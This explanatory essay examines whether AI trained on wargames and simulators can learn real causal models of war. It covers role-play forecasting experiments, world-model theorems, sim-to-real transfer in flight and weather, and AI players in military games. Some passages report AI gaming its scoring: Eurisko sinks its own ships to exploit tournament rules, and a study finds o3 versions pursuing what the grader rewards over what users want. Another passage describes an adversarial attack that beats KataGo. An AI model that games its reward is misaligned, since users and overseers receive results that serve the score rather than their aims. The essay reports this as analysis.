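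The 2026 Iran war looks more like a case of leaders discounting a warning, but the evidence is incomplete. John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser in his first term, says the Strait of Hormuz was central to their discussions of a war. The White House says it was prepared for anything Iran might do and had destroyed numerous mines and more than 40 minelaying vessels. According to the Times, Trump may have expected Iran's government to fall before it could close the strait. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy* concludes that the war confirmed much of what American analysts had predicted, but that their analysis had little influence on the decision to fight.

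People may be especially likely to dismiss a game when its outcome is unexpected. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes how executives at a New Zealand electricity company acted out the roles of rival generators to see how a new market would work. They ignored the exercise because the behaviour in it was so far from what they believed would happen. A manager later said that the exercise had "already foretold the future", and the company suffered for having ignored it.

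### Experiments on predicting decisions

Green tested whether acting out a conflict helps people predict its outcome. He gave participants descriptions of real conflicts, with the names disguised, and a list of decisions that might have followed. Some students picked the decision they thought most likely. Experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, did the same using whatever methods they liked. Other students acted out the conflict in groups, each playing someone involved in it, and the decision a group reached counted as its forecast.

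The first study covered six situations. Averaged across them, role-play forecasts were right 64% of the time (158 forecasts), game theorists' forecasts 37% (99) and unaided students' forecasts 28% (207). Critics suggested that Green had chosen conflicts that didn't suit game theory, so he added three of the kinds that game theorists had written about. He also dropped one of the original six because it involved no interaction between opposing parties. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) gives the results for all eight.

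| Conflict | Guessing | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest over public funding | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football pay dispute | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Appliance maker's plan to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telephone company takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Investment in a new plant | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
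| Employee's pay grievance | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria's dispute over water | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

Role-play was the most accurate method in all eight conflicts. If it were no better than asking game theorists, the chance of it beating them every time would be one in 256. The most common role-play result was right in seven conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists. Game theorists who had more experience or spent longer on the task did no better than the others.

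Imagining the other side's point of view doesn't seem to be enough to predict how a conflict will go. Green and Armstrong (2009), in *Role thinking*, asked 27 naval postgraduate students and 103 second-year university students to think through the roles without acting them out. The naval students' predictions were right 31% of the time and the others' 33%, against 28% for guessing. Groups that acted out the roles were right 60% of the time. One plausible explanation is that a conflict depends on a series of reactions that are hard for one person to predict alone, but that people produce naturally when they argue with each other.

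These results are impressive for such an inexpensive method, and they are the best controlled evidence that human players can anticipate decisions. But the 105 role-play forecasts concern only eight conflicts, and Green acknowledges that he can't show that the eight are representative. Dropping one situation from the first study cut the game theorists' average from 37% to 28%, almost level with the students. The game theorists apparently didn't build formal models, so the experiments tested their judgement more than game theory itself.

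The lists of options made the task easier than a real forecast. For six of the eight conflicts, people compiled the list after the conflict had ended. Green also asked five people to compare the options with the real decisions. For three conflicts, most of the five thought that no option matched completely.

Only one of the eight was a conflict between countries. In 1975 Iraq and Syria moved troops to their border after Syria began filling a reservoir on the Euphrates, which reduced the flow of water into Iraq. Participants chose between Iraq declaring war, Iraq bombing the dam and Syria releasing more water. Nine of ten role-play groups correctly chose the release of water, as did six of eight game theorists. One case is far too little evidence to estimate how accurate role-play would be for international crises, let alone for wars. The experiments also tested only what people would decide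 to do, so they provide no evidence that players can predict who would win a battle.

### Should a wargame predict?

Many wargamers would object to judging wargames by how well they predict real wars. Rubel (2019), in *Wargaming for Innovation*, calls wargames "revelatory and indicative, not predictive and prescriptive". Someone who took part in Iran wargames for 15 years similarly writes in Zeteo that the games are not about predicting the future with certainty. On this view, a game succeeds if players notice a problem they had overlooked. The first Pearl Harbor game succeeded in this sense because Japan changed its plan and avoided the losses in the game, although those losses would count as an error if the game were judged as a forecast.

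This is a good defence of games as a way to find possibilities, and it fits the best cases from the Naval War College. But armed forces also use games to choose between plans and to decide what to buy. In 1962 a game helped persuade Defense Secretary Robert McNamara to create a division that would move by helicopter. Anyone who prefers a plan because it did better in a game is predicting that it would also do better in a war, so they can't dismiss a bad result on the grounds that the game was never meant to predict anything.

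The distinction also matters to anyone who wants to train an AI on wargame records. If players close the strait in nine games out of ten, that doesn't mean a real closure is 90% likely. The organisers may have written most of the scenarios to explore a closure, or invited the same experts every time.

A wargame's record contains the players' moves and the results of those moves. The moves are real decisions, although the players know that nobody will die and may understand the enemy poorly. The results come from rules or umpires, so an AI that learns to predict them learns what the umpires believed, including their mistakes. Before the United States entered the Second World War, the head of the Army's tank-destroyer programme supplied the guide that umpires used to decide how effective his vehicles were. The vehicles did very well in exercises. Troops then used them too aggressively in their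 first battles, with what Caffrey calls tragic results. Training an AI on more exercises that used the same guide would have increased its confidence without improving its accuracy.

Some wargame results don't come from a consistent rule. *Wargames* (Haffa and Patton, 2001) draws on the writers' experience as players and assessors in the US armed services' main annual games. In one game, the computer modellers fell so far behind the players that the lead assessor had to use what Haffa and Patton call the "MSU" model, for "make stuff up". The assessors used calculations made before the game to produce a reasonable but somewhat favourable estimate of American losses to a huge missile attack, and explained their reasoning to the players the next morning. If the archive kept only the number of losses, an AI couldn't distinguish it from the output of a detailed simulation.

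The most useful records would therefore include the players' reasons, the rules, the umpires' changes and any results that somebody overruled. The Naval War College's interwar games are promising because rule books with large charts of torpedo effects survive, according to speakers in a discussion at the Hoover Institution. The teachers varied Japan's strengths from game to game, so an AI could compare how officers responded to strong and weak torpedoes. Replaying the old moves with accurate torpedo data would correct some of the results, but only up to the first battle that turned out differently. After that, the officers would have seen different losses and might have given different orders, and there is no record of what those orders would have been.

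## What does an AI learn when it is trained in a simulator?

A wargame record shows an AI only the moves that the players made. In a simulator, the AI can choose its own moves, see what follows and try again millions of times. Developers usually do this with reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error to get a high score. An AI might score well through habits that happen to work, without a theory of combat. But two theorems give conditions under which an AI can succeed only if it has learned how its surroundings respond to actions.

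### Coping with changes

Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns an agent, meaning an AI that makes decisions, in surroundings that can change. Each change is an intervention on some variable, such as the weather or the size of a garrison. The agent knows which intervention has taken place but cannot practise under the new conditions. Its regret is how far its average result falls short of the best possible one. If its regret stays small under a wide enough range of interventions, anyone who can see its decisions can reconstruct an approximate causal model from them. Lower regret means a more accurate model, and an agent with no regret must have learned the exact one.

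The proof works by finding the points at which the AI changes its prediction. Suppose 20% of the towns in a region are weakly defended, and an AI has to predict whether the next town's defence is weak or strong. It should predict "strong". A tester then removes the garrison from a random share of the towns and tells the AI how large that share is. The AI should switch to "weak" once the share passes 37.5%, because at that point 37.5% + (62.5% × 20%) = 50% of the towns are weakly defended. A tester who didn't know the 20% figure could calculate it from the point where the AI switched. By intervening on other variables too, the tester can work out which variables affect which, and how strongly.

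The theorem applies only to an agent that can cope with interventions on every variable that matters. An agent that copes with fewer may have learned only part of the causal model. The theorem also covers only decisions that don't affect the surroundings, such as forecasts and diagnoses. Sending a second brigade changes the battle, so the proof doesn't cover it, although Richens and Everitt expect that the proof can be extended. The theorem also doesn't show that training will produce an agent that can cope with all the necessary interventions. If the training data aren't enough to determine the causal model, no agent can learn it from them.

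### Pursuing many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, dealt with agents whose actions do change their surroundings. Their environment has a set of states and a set of actions. For each action in each state, there is a probability P of moving to any particular next state. The environment's rules stay the same, but the agent has to achieve many different goals, such as reaching a ridge, then crossing a river, then taking a town. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that is good enough at such goals must contain a world model, in the sense that its choices reveal an estimate P̂ of each probability. The error in the estimate is at most:

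|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If δ = 0.1, the agent is at least 90% as likely as the best possible agent to achieve each of these goals.

The estimate comes from giving the agent a choice between two goals. For example, it might have to fire 50 missiles and get either at most k hits or more than k hits, and its first action commits it to one of these goals. If each missile has a 30% chance of hitting, the best choice is "more than k" for every k up to 14 and "at most k" from 15 onwards. So if the agent switches at 15, we can infer a hit rate of about 15/50 = 30%.

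The bound is much less useful for rare events. With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the estimate for an event of probability 0.5 is within about 0.105 of the truth. For an event of probability 0.01, the error could be as large as √(0.0198/45), or about 0.021, which is twice the event's probability. The agent could therefore treat the event as impossible or as about three times as likely as it is. Over a 100-day campaign, an event with a 1% chance of happening each day has a 63% chance of happening at least once, but at 3% a day that chance rises to 95%. Guaranteeing an error below 0.001 for the 1% event would require an agent that could handle goals of about 22,000 steps.

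An agent's world model may be more accurate than the theorem's bound guarantees. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions, but the models recovered from their choices were still fairly accurate on average. These models became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. However, an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action needs no world model. An AI rewarded only for the exchange of losses on each turn might therefore learn very little about how a campaign develops.

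Even a perfect world model of this kind can leave out some causes. It gives the probability of each next state but need not identify which of two simultaneous events caused the other. If a unit's radio fails and the unit retreats in the same turn, an agent can plan well knowing only that the two occur together. To work out whether better radios would prevent retreats, it would need to know whether the radio failure caused the retreat. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

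### Would the guarantee hold for a real war?

Both theorems apply to whatever environment the agent does well in. If that environment is a simulator, P depends on the rules and numbers its programmers chose, and the agent's success shows that the agent has a good model of the simulator. Reaching the same conclusion about war would require showing that the agent can achieve a wide range of long goals in real wars. War would also have to meet four assumptions that Richens and colleagues make about the environment.

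The environment must have a finite number of states and actions. A computer simulator meets this condition because its programmers decide what a unit can do, but nobody has a complete list of what each side can do in a war. If a simulator allowed the Strait of Hormuz to be closed only with mines, an agent trained in it couldn't learn about the drones and missiles that Iran mainly used.

The agent must also see the complete state of the environment, which no commander can. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this requirement and allows agents to choose partly at random, provided that δ is below 0.5, but its guarantee is weaker. With the same δ and goals of up to 51 steps, the largest possible error for the event with a probability of 0.01 rises from about 0.021 to about 0.087.

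The extension also requires goals that refer to the true state of the environment, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. A simulator can score an agent this way because it tracks every unit, including those the agent hasn't found. In a war, a headquarters has to judge success from its own reports. Cifuentes points out that when goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. The result might also fail if the agent were penalised for taking too long, as commanders usually are.

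A third assumption is that the probabilities stay the same over time, but human enemies change them on purpose, as the Japanese did when they found a new way to defend islands against the US Marines. A theorist could restore the assumption by counting the enemy's current doctrine as part of the state, but then the agent couldn't see the whole state.

Finally, it must be possible to reach every state from every other state, because the proof requires the agent to return to the same situation and try the same action many times. An operator can restart a simulator, but nobody can bring back dead soldiers or undo a nuclear strike. The assumption is therefore least realistic for the most important decisions. These theorems don't guarantee that an AI can learn a good model of war, but these limits don't show that it can't.

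### Two simulators and a divided enemy

A simple battle shows how a correct model of a simulator can lead to bad decisions. An agent commands 100 units against 100 enemy units of equal quality. If the two forces meet all at once, they destroy each other under both the square law and the linear law.

Now suppose the enemy is divided into two groups of 50, and the agent fights them one after the other. In the simulator that uses the square law, the agent has √(100² − 50²) ≈ 87 units left after the first fight and √(100² − 50² − 50²) ≈ 71 after the second, so dividing the enemy saves it about 71 units. In the one that uses the linear law, it has 50 left after the first fight and none after the second, so dividing the enemy saves none.

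Suppose also that the agent can divide the enemy only with a diversion that costs it 20 units.

| Plan | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| Fight all 100 at once | Both sides destroyed | Both sides destroyed |
| Fight two groups of 50 in turn | Agent wins with 71 left | Both sides destroyed |
| Lose 20 units in a diversion, then fight the two groups in turn | Agent wins with 37 left | Enemy wins with 20 left |

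An agent trained under the square law will order the diversion, and one trained under the linear law will not. Each has learned a correct causal model of its own simulator, in the sense of the theorems, and makes the right decision there without exploiting a loophole in the rules. But the agent trained under the square law would lose its whole force and leave 20 enemy units standing if real combat followed the linear law, and the agent trained under the linear law would miss a victory if real combat followed the square law.

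The developers would need evidence from real combat to find the mistake, but researchers have not been able to tell the two laws apart using the daily records of past battles.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong mechanism

An AI that only learns to predict what happens next may not even learn the simulator's own rules. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

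Vafa and colleagues then trained the model further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. In the simulator, this force followed Newton's law, so it depended on the masses of the planet and the sun and the distance between them. The model's predictions were poor. The researchers searched for the formula that best described its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and found five different formulas. None was Newton's law, and most left out distance. When they ran the same search on the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they found Newton's law every time.

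The researchers found a similar problem in the board game Othello. They tested whether a model trained to predict moves could reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The model had apparently learned enough to predict legal moves without learning the whole position. An AI could likewise predict a campaign's daily losses accurately without representing what makes units collapse.

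In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied that the planetary result depended on how Vafa and colleagues had designed their model. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise to the training data to stop small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions they gave the model.

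A model given 100 past positions of a planet encoded the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly in its internal activity (R² of about 0.998), but encoded the force less well (about 0.9). A model given only two past positions encoded the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well. What the first model encoded resembles Kepler's description of the orbits, and what the second encoded resembles Newton's explanation of them.

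The ellipse model made better long-range predictions, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would choose it. That would be reasonable as long as nothing disturbed the planets, but an ellipse fitted to a planet's past positions doesn't show where the planet would go if something pushed it. Liu and colleagues got the Newtonian model partly because they already knew from physics that two successive positions are enough to determine the next one. Nobody has comparable knowledge about combat, where exhaustion and supply shortages can build up over weeks.

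Later evidence is more encouraging. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, trained six video-generating models on about 5,200 simulated videos of hanging lamps during earthquakes. The training rewarded accurate video and included no physical laws. Five of the six models still learned that wide swings take longer than narrow ones, an effect that accounted for less than 1% of the motion in the training videos. When the researchers changed the shaking halfway through a video, the best model followed the change accurately in 60 of 63 tests. These models may have done better because the earthquakes pushed the lamps in many different ways, while nothing disturbed the simulated planets.

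The models did less well with sudden events. Li and colleagues trained the best one on a block rocking on the floor. It learned that wider rocking takes longer, but it reproduced only 31% of the speed the block should have lost at each impact. Giving the model accurate earlier frames reduced its overall error but didn't fix the impacts. In a separate test on the lamps, removing part of the model made its error 4.5 times larger, yet it still followed the pendulum's laws. A model's average error is therefore a poor guide to whether it has learned the right mechanism. This matters for war because an ambush or sudden collapse may take up very little of the training data and still decide a battle.

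### Training in many simulators

Developers can avoid relying on one simulator by training an agent in many. Roboticists call this domain randomisation. Settings such as friction or weight change at the start of each practice run, so the agent has to cope with a range of conditions. A military version could vary the accuracy of weapons, the speed of supply convoys or the formula for calculating losses.

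*FoLaSim* (Gu and Yan, 2026) found that varied training helped a model predict the movements of new simulated robot arms. Gu and Yan trained one model on an arm whose properties never changed and another on arms with varied weights and motors. Both models could use 18 seconds of an arm's earlier movements as evidence. On new arms, the model with varied training had 82% less error than the other, and its forecasts captured 90% of the difference in motion between the arms. The other model did not use the evidence. When Gu and Yan gave the model with varied training the earlier movements of the wrong arm, its error rose above what it was with no evidence, so it had clearly learned to use the evidence.

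An agent could do the same with the divided enemy. If it has trained under both laws, it can fight the first group and count its own survivors. If 87 are left, it should conclude that the square law applies and attack the second group. If 50 are left, it should conclude that the linear law applies and withdraw if it can.

This strategy depends on memory, which is also important in the theory. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that does as well as possible on average across a set of simulators and then moves to the real environment without further training. Under certain conditions, its total shortfall over H steps, compared with the best possible agent for the real environment, grows only about as fast as √H, so the average shortfall per step becomes very small in a long task. The agent does this by using what it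 has already seen to work out which simulator it seems to be in. As before, it must be able to get from any state to any other; otherwise, the shortfall can grow in proportion to H.

The most important condition is that one of the simulators matches the real environment exactly. Chen and colleagues assume that the developers have included such a simulator, though the agent doesn't know which one it is. This can be a reasonable approximation for a robot arm, because engineers know the relevant physics and are mostly uncertain about numbers such as friction. For a war, developers may not know what to vary. Changing the accuracy of every rifle by 50% doesn't help if the simulated soldiers can't stop firing when they are frightened.

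Real data can help developers choose which simulators to include. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) analyses a method that fits the range of simulator settings to records from the real environment. The paper proves that, with enough data, the fitted range narrows to the correct settings. But the real environment must again be one of the candidates, so more data can't make up for a mechanism that the developers left out. The data must also distinguish the real environment from the other candidates, and every recorded event must be possible under every candidate range of settings.

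In the divided-enemy example, suppose real combat follows the square law and the agent has trained under both laws. It beats the first group, counts 87 survivors, correctly identifies the law and attacks the second group, expecting to finish with 71. But the second group has meanwhile dug in, and each of its units is now three times as effective. None of the training simulators included this possibility. The agent's strength is 100² − 50² = 7,500 and the defenders' is 3 × 50² = 7,500, so the two sides destroy each other.

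## When have skills learned in simulators worked in the real world?

Flying has produced the clearest successes. AI agents trained in simulators have flown real fighter aircraft against human pilots and beaten human champions at racing small drones. The simulators were inexact, and engineers usually corrected part of the error with data from real flights.

### Fighter aircraft

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest in simulated dogfights (close-range fights between two aircraft). *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the organisers built the simulator around open-source flight software and gave eight teams computer opponents to practise against. The most advanced opponent had learned by fighting earlier versions of itself. The winning agent, from the company Heron Systems, then beat a graduate of the F-16 weapons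 instructor course 5–0, mostly with very accurate shots as the two aircraft first met. The agent had perfect information about both aircraft, which DeMay and colleagues admit was unrealistic. A real aircraft has to use imperfect sensors to work out where its opponent is.

The next step was the X-62A, an F-16 modified for testing. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems when AI agents first flew it, but noted "some differences" from the simulated results. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* gives an example. The company's agents fought millions of simulated dogfights a day, and before the flights, they were expected to win more than 90% of the fights they began on the attack. But pilots on early test flights found that the AI closed in too aggressively when it was about to fire. They suggested a rule of thumb for how fast to close at each range. Engineers added it to the training, and the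 AI flew more precisely and safely on later flights.

The effort took 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software in under a year (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). Some of those changes presumably concerned the aircraft's safety systems and not the AI's tactics. The X-62A then fought F-16s with human pilots, coming within 2,000 feet of them at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots on board could switch off the AI but never had to during the dogfights. The developers fed the flight data back into the simulator for more training. *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, 2024) reports that after about two dozen such flights, some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots, but it gives no scores.

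Later projects seem to have needed less correction. In 2025 Lockheed Martin and the US Air Force Test Pilot School trained dozens of agents to evade missiles in simplified simulations with randomly varied settings. Aerospace America reports that the best agents moved on to more detailed simulators and that at least five reached the final phase, which consisted of half a dozen live flights. The agents mostly rolled and weaved as the pilots expected, but one turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which left the crew floating out of their seats. Lockheed Martin told The Aviationist (2026) that its engineers could develop and test updates within hours. The participants concluded that the skills had carried over to the real aircraft. But the missiles were simulated, so the flights could not show whether the agents would have evaded real ones.

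In 2026 the agents began to use real sensors. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a real jet over eight flights, after three months of integration and ground tests. An infrared sensor on the X-62A tracked the target, whereas earlier tests had used simulated target data. The source is a company press release and doesn't give the number of failed attempts. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent in a separate programme was flying a modified standard F-16. However, the programme's outgoing manager said that "many hard questions remain" about how such agents would perform in the confusion of modern war.

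### Drone racing

Success is easier to measure in drone racing, because every race has a time and usually a winner. Pilots steer small four-rotor drones through a course of gates while watching video from an onboard camera. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) trained an AI called Swift to do this in a simulator. Training in the simulator alone gives poor results on a real drone, because the simulator gets the drone's motion slightly wrong and the real drone's estimates of its own position contain errors.

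The researchers needed only a small amount of real flying to measure both errors. They flew a drone around the real track while outside cameras recorded exactly where it was. They compared its real motion with the simulated motion, and its own estimate of its position with the cameras' measurement. Then they built statistical models of the errors, added them to the simulator and trained Swift again.

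Swift won 5 of 9 races against one champion, 4 of 7 against another and 6 of 9 against a third. If Swift had been only as good as its opponents, it would still have won at least 15 of the 25 races about a fifth of the time. The races show that it had reached the champions' level, but not that it was better. It lost only two of the ten races because it was slower. In four it hit a gate, and in four it collided with its opponent, which it had no way of taking into account.

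In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) relied more on varied training. They changed most of the drone's simulated properties by 40% or 50% from one practice run to the next, and used real flight data mainly to work out the camera's angle after crashes and repairs. Their drone won an independently organised contest in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 and knocked out three human champions. The results list no finishing time for any of the three humans, or for either drone in the final, which makes the wins less decisive. The simulator predicted real lap times closely but was worse at predicting crashes, because it didn't accurately represent the errors in the drone's vision.

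A human won the next season's final in January 2026, when Minchan Kim beat another team's AI drone five heats to four after it clipped a gate in the last heat. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) quotes a researcher from the losing team, who said that unfamiliar lighting can affect the camera and that another drone flying close by can make the AI lose control. When four AI drones raced each other that day, only one finished. Flying near other drones was one of the hardest parts to get right, even though none of these drones was trying to shoot another down.

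### Weather forecasting

AI has also learned to forecast the weather very well, mainly from records rather than by acting in a simulator. Google DeepMind trained its GraphCast model on 39 years of global weather at six-hour intervals, or about 57,000 snapshots. These snapshots are reconstructions, in which a physical model fills the gaps between observations. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) reports that GraphCast was more accurate than Europe's leading physical model on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length. Its successor GenCast, which gives probabilities, beat the probabilistic forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 97% of 1,320 measures.

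Those scores mostly reflect ordinary weather. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) studies "gray swans", plausible extreme events that nobody has observed. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether AI could forecast such events. They removed every category 3 to 5 tropical cyclone from a model's training data and then had it forecast category 5 storms. The model predicted storms that were much too weak. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean's data, the model could still forecast them there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

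Something similar happened in April 2024, when Dubai had about twice as much rain as the region's highest total in GraphCast's training data. GraphCast forecast the storm eight days ahead, and Sun and colleagues attribute this to its having learned from comparable storms elsewhere. However, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found that the European physical model was consistently more accurate on record-breaking weather than GraphCast and other AI models, which tended to underestimate how extreme the events would be.

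The physical model has an advantage here because its equations also apply to winds stronger than any on record. No equation for combat is trusted that far, so a military AI would have no equally good model to fall back on in an unprecedented campaign. AI can still help to explore what might happen. Hakim and Agrawal searched for small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona in 2022 that would have sent it west towards the US coast, like Hurricane Sandy in 2012. They found a storm with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. But their model could not represent the hurricane's core in detail, and they don't know how much that matters.

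### Why these skills carried over

The flying agents succeeded because engineers knew the relevant physics, mistakes showed up quickly and real tests were fairly cheap. The equations for a drone's motion are well established, and the remaining errors were small enough to measure or to handle by training under varied conditions. Transfer is harder for long-range air combat, where the result depends more on sensors and missiles. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) notes that real data are scarce, expensive and often classified, and that skills transfer better when the simulated aircraft, sensors and weapons are closer to the real ones. Enemy missiles are hard to simulate that closely because an enemy has good reason to keep their performance secret.

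The drones either passed through a gate or hit it, which gave feedback within seconds. Weather forecasters wait longer, but they can check a new set of forecasts every day. They can't run experiments on the atmosphere, so they have to rely on these constant checks instead.

The teams could risk failure because a failed test cost them little. Bahnam and colleagues flew their most reliable controller 43 times and completed 38 of the flights. A crashed racing drone has to be repaired and recalibrated. An F-16 costs far more, but a safety pilot can take over before an error causes a crash.

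The score also measured the same thing in the simulator as in reality, at least in the races. Developers want a drone that flies laps faster, so a faster simulated lap is a real improvement at the task. In a wargame, however, a higher score may come from a mistake in the rules.

### Agents that learned the game

In 1981 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered a national tournament of *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, a naval wargame set in space. Each player designed a fleet within a fixed budget, under long, complicated rules. Lenat used his program Eurisko, which proposed designs, tested them in simulated battles and revised its own rules of thumb. Its final fleet consisted mostly of slow, heavily armoured ships with many small weapons. Human players thought the fleet ridiculous, but it won the tournament.

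The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko found another weakness in them. A fleet's agility now mattered, and damaged ships reduced it, so Eurisko's fleet sank its own damaged ships. Lenat won again, then retired from the tournament after the organisers said they would stop holding it if he came back. In *EURISKO* (1983), he estimated that he deserved about 60% of the credit for the first victory and the program 40%, since he had sorted through its ideas and discarded the bad ones.

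A strange strategy is not necessarily a loophole. Human players could have been too attached to large, fast ships, and a real navy might learn something from a fleet of small, cheap ones. Sinking its own ships looks much more like a loophole, because a real navy would be abandoning crews and ships it might repair. But both ideas won, so the game alone could not show which was a loophole. Flying the missile-evading agent's odd left turn on the X-62A could at least show that the manoeuvre was physically possible.

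Agents can have serious weaknesses even in games whose rules their simulator reproduces perfectly. KataGo, a Go program, learned by playing itself and became much stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to beat it, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, although human amateurs could easily beat the opponent. Its main tactic was to let KataGo form a large ring of stones and then surround the ring, which KataGo did not recognise as a danger until too late. One of the researchers, a strong amateur player, learned the tactic and beat a top program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

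In Go, there is no gap between simulator and reality, so the weakness came from what the programs had learned. These positions had rarely come up when KataGo played itself, because good players don't normally create them. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the weakness. The table shows how often newly trained attackers beat each defence.

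| Defence | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| Training on examples of the ring attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

The defences protected against some known attacks, but most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. Go is close to the best case for a developer, with simple rules, complete information and unlimited practice. A military AI could likewise beat every opponent it had trained against but lose to a weaker one that had studied it.

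An agent might also learn to do what its scoring system rewards instead of what its users want. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often chose what the grader rewarded. The experiment didn't involve wargames, but it suggests a risk for an AI that trains on umpires' scores. If the umpires overrate tank destroyers, the AI could learn to recommend them even if it has other information suggesting that they work badly.

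### AI players in military wargames

AI has done well at strategy games in which players can't see everything. Straka and Schmid report in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that their agent reached first place among more than 5,000 players of an online game of conquest with hidden armies. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) achieved superhuman play in a version of chess where each player sees only part of the board (*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*). Hidden information is therefore no longer a good reason to expect AI to lose a military wargame if the rules are fixed and the AI can practise enough.

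The US Marine Corps is about to run a more direct test. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*, describes an online tournament that the Corps announced in October. Service members, government civilians and defence contractors will play against an AI from the company Strategy Robot in scenarios with drone swarms and aircraft carriers. The AI adapts to its opponents instead of following a script. The Corps scheduled the tournament to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, so there are no results yet.

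If the AI wins, it will have found better moves than those particular opponents within the rules of the game's software, Command Professional Edition. That would make it a valuable practice opponent for officers used to predictable computer enemies, but the win would not be evidence that the software correctly calculates the damage a drone swarm does to a carrier. Knowledge of real war could even put the human players at a disadvantage wherever the software is wrong. The pilot who lost the AlphaDogfight final had used tactics like those for a real F-16, against an agent that only had to win in the simulator.

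Results from other military simulators have the same limitation. In *IFPV*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a planner from several language-model agents with different roles. It raised mission success by 19.4% and cut costs by 41.7% compared with a language model that wrote the whole plan in one step. They also replaced the usual scripted enemy with one that predicted where important units would go, and the new enemy suppressed the plans 31.8% more effectively. This is a good reason to distrust plans that have beaten only a scripted enemy. But the planner, the enemy and the scores all depend on one simulator, and *IFPV* warns that skills learned through reinforcement learning often fail to carry over when weapons or deployments change.

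A German project simulated fights between fleets of uncrewed vessels. Defense.info's *Integration Over Numbers* (2026) reports that the outcome depended more on how well a fleet's capabilities worked together than on how many vessels it had or how good each one was. This is a causal claim about fleets, and it is only as reliable as the simulator's rules for how vessels share information and support each other. The project also found that tactics from specialised AI agents usually beat those from language models, which is a fair comparison of the two kinds of AI in that simulator.

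Other experiments have measured speed. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that two groups of 16 officer-students using AI played nine turns between them in under three hours, while groups without AI played one or two turns each. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the best AI tool in an Air Force experiment produced plans faster and with fewer errors than military professionals. Playing more turns lets officers examine more possibilities, but neither experiment compared the plans with the results of a real operation.

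### Which levels of war meet the conditions?

Engagements come closest to the conditions under which flying skills carried over, and political decisions are furthest from them.

| | Engagement | Campaign | Political decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known mechanisms | Good for flight and many weapons, poor for fear and confusion | Good for parts of movement and supply, poor for command and morale | No established equations |
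| Feedback | Seconds to days | Weeks to months | Sometimes years, and often ambiguous |
| Real tests | Test ranges and exercises | Large exercises, at great expense and without real losses | No safe way to test a real crisis |

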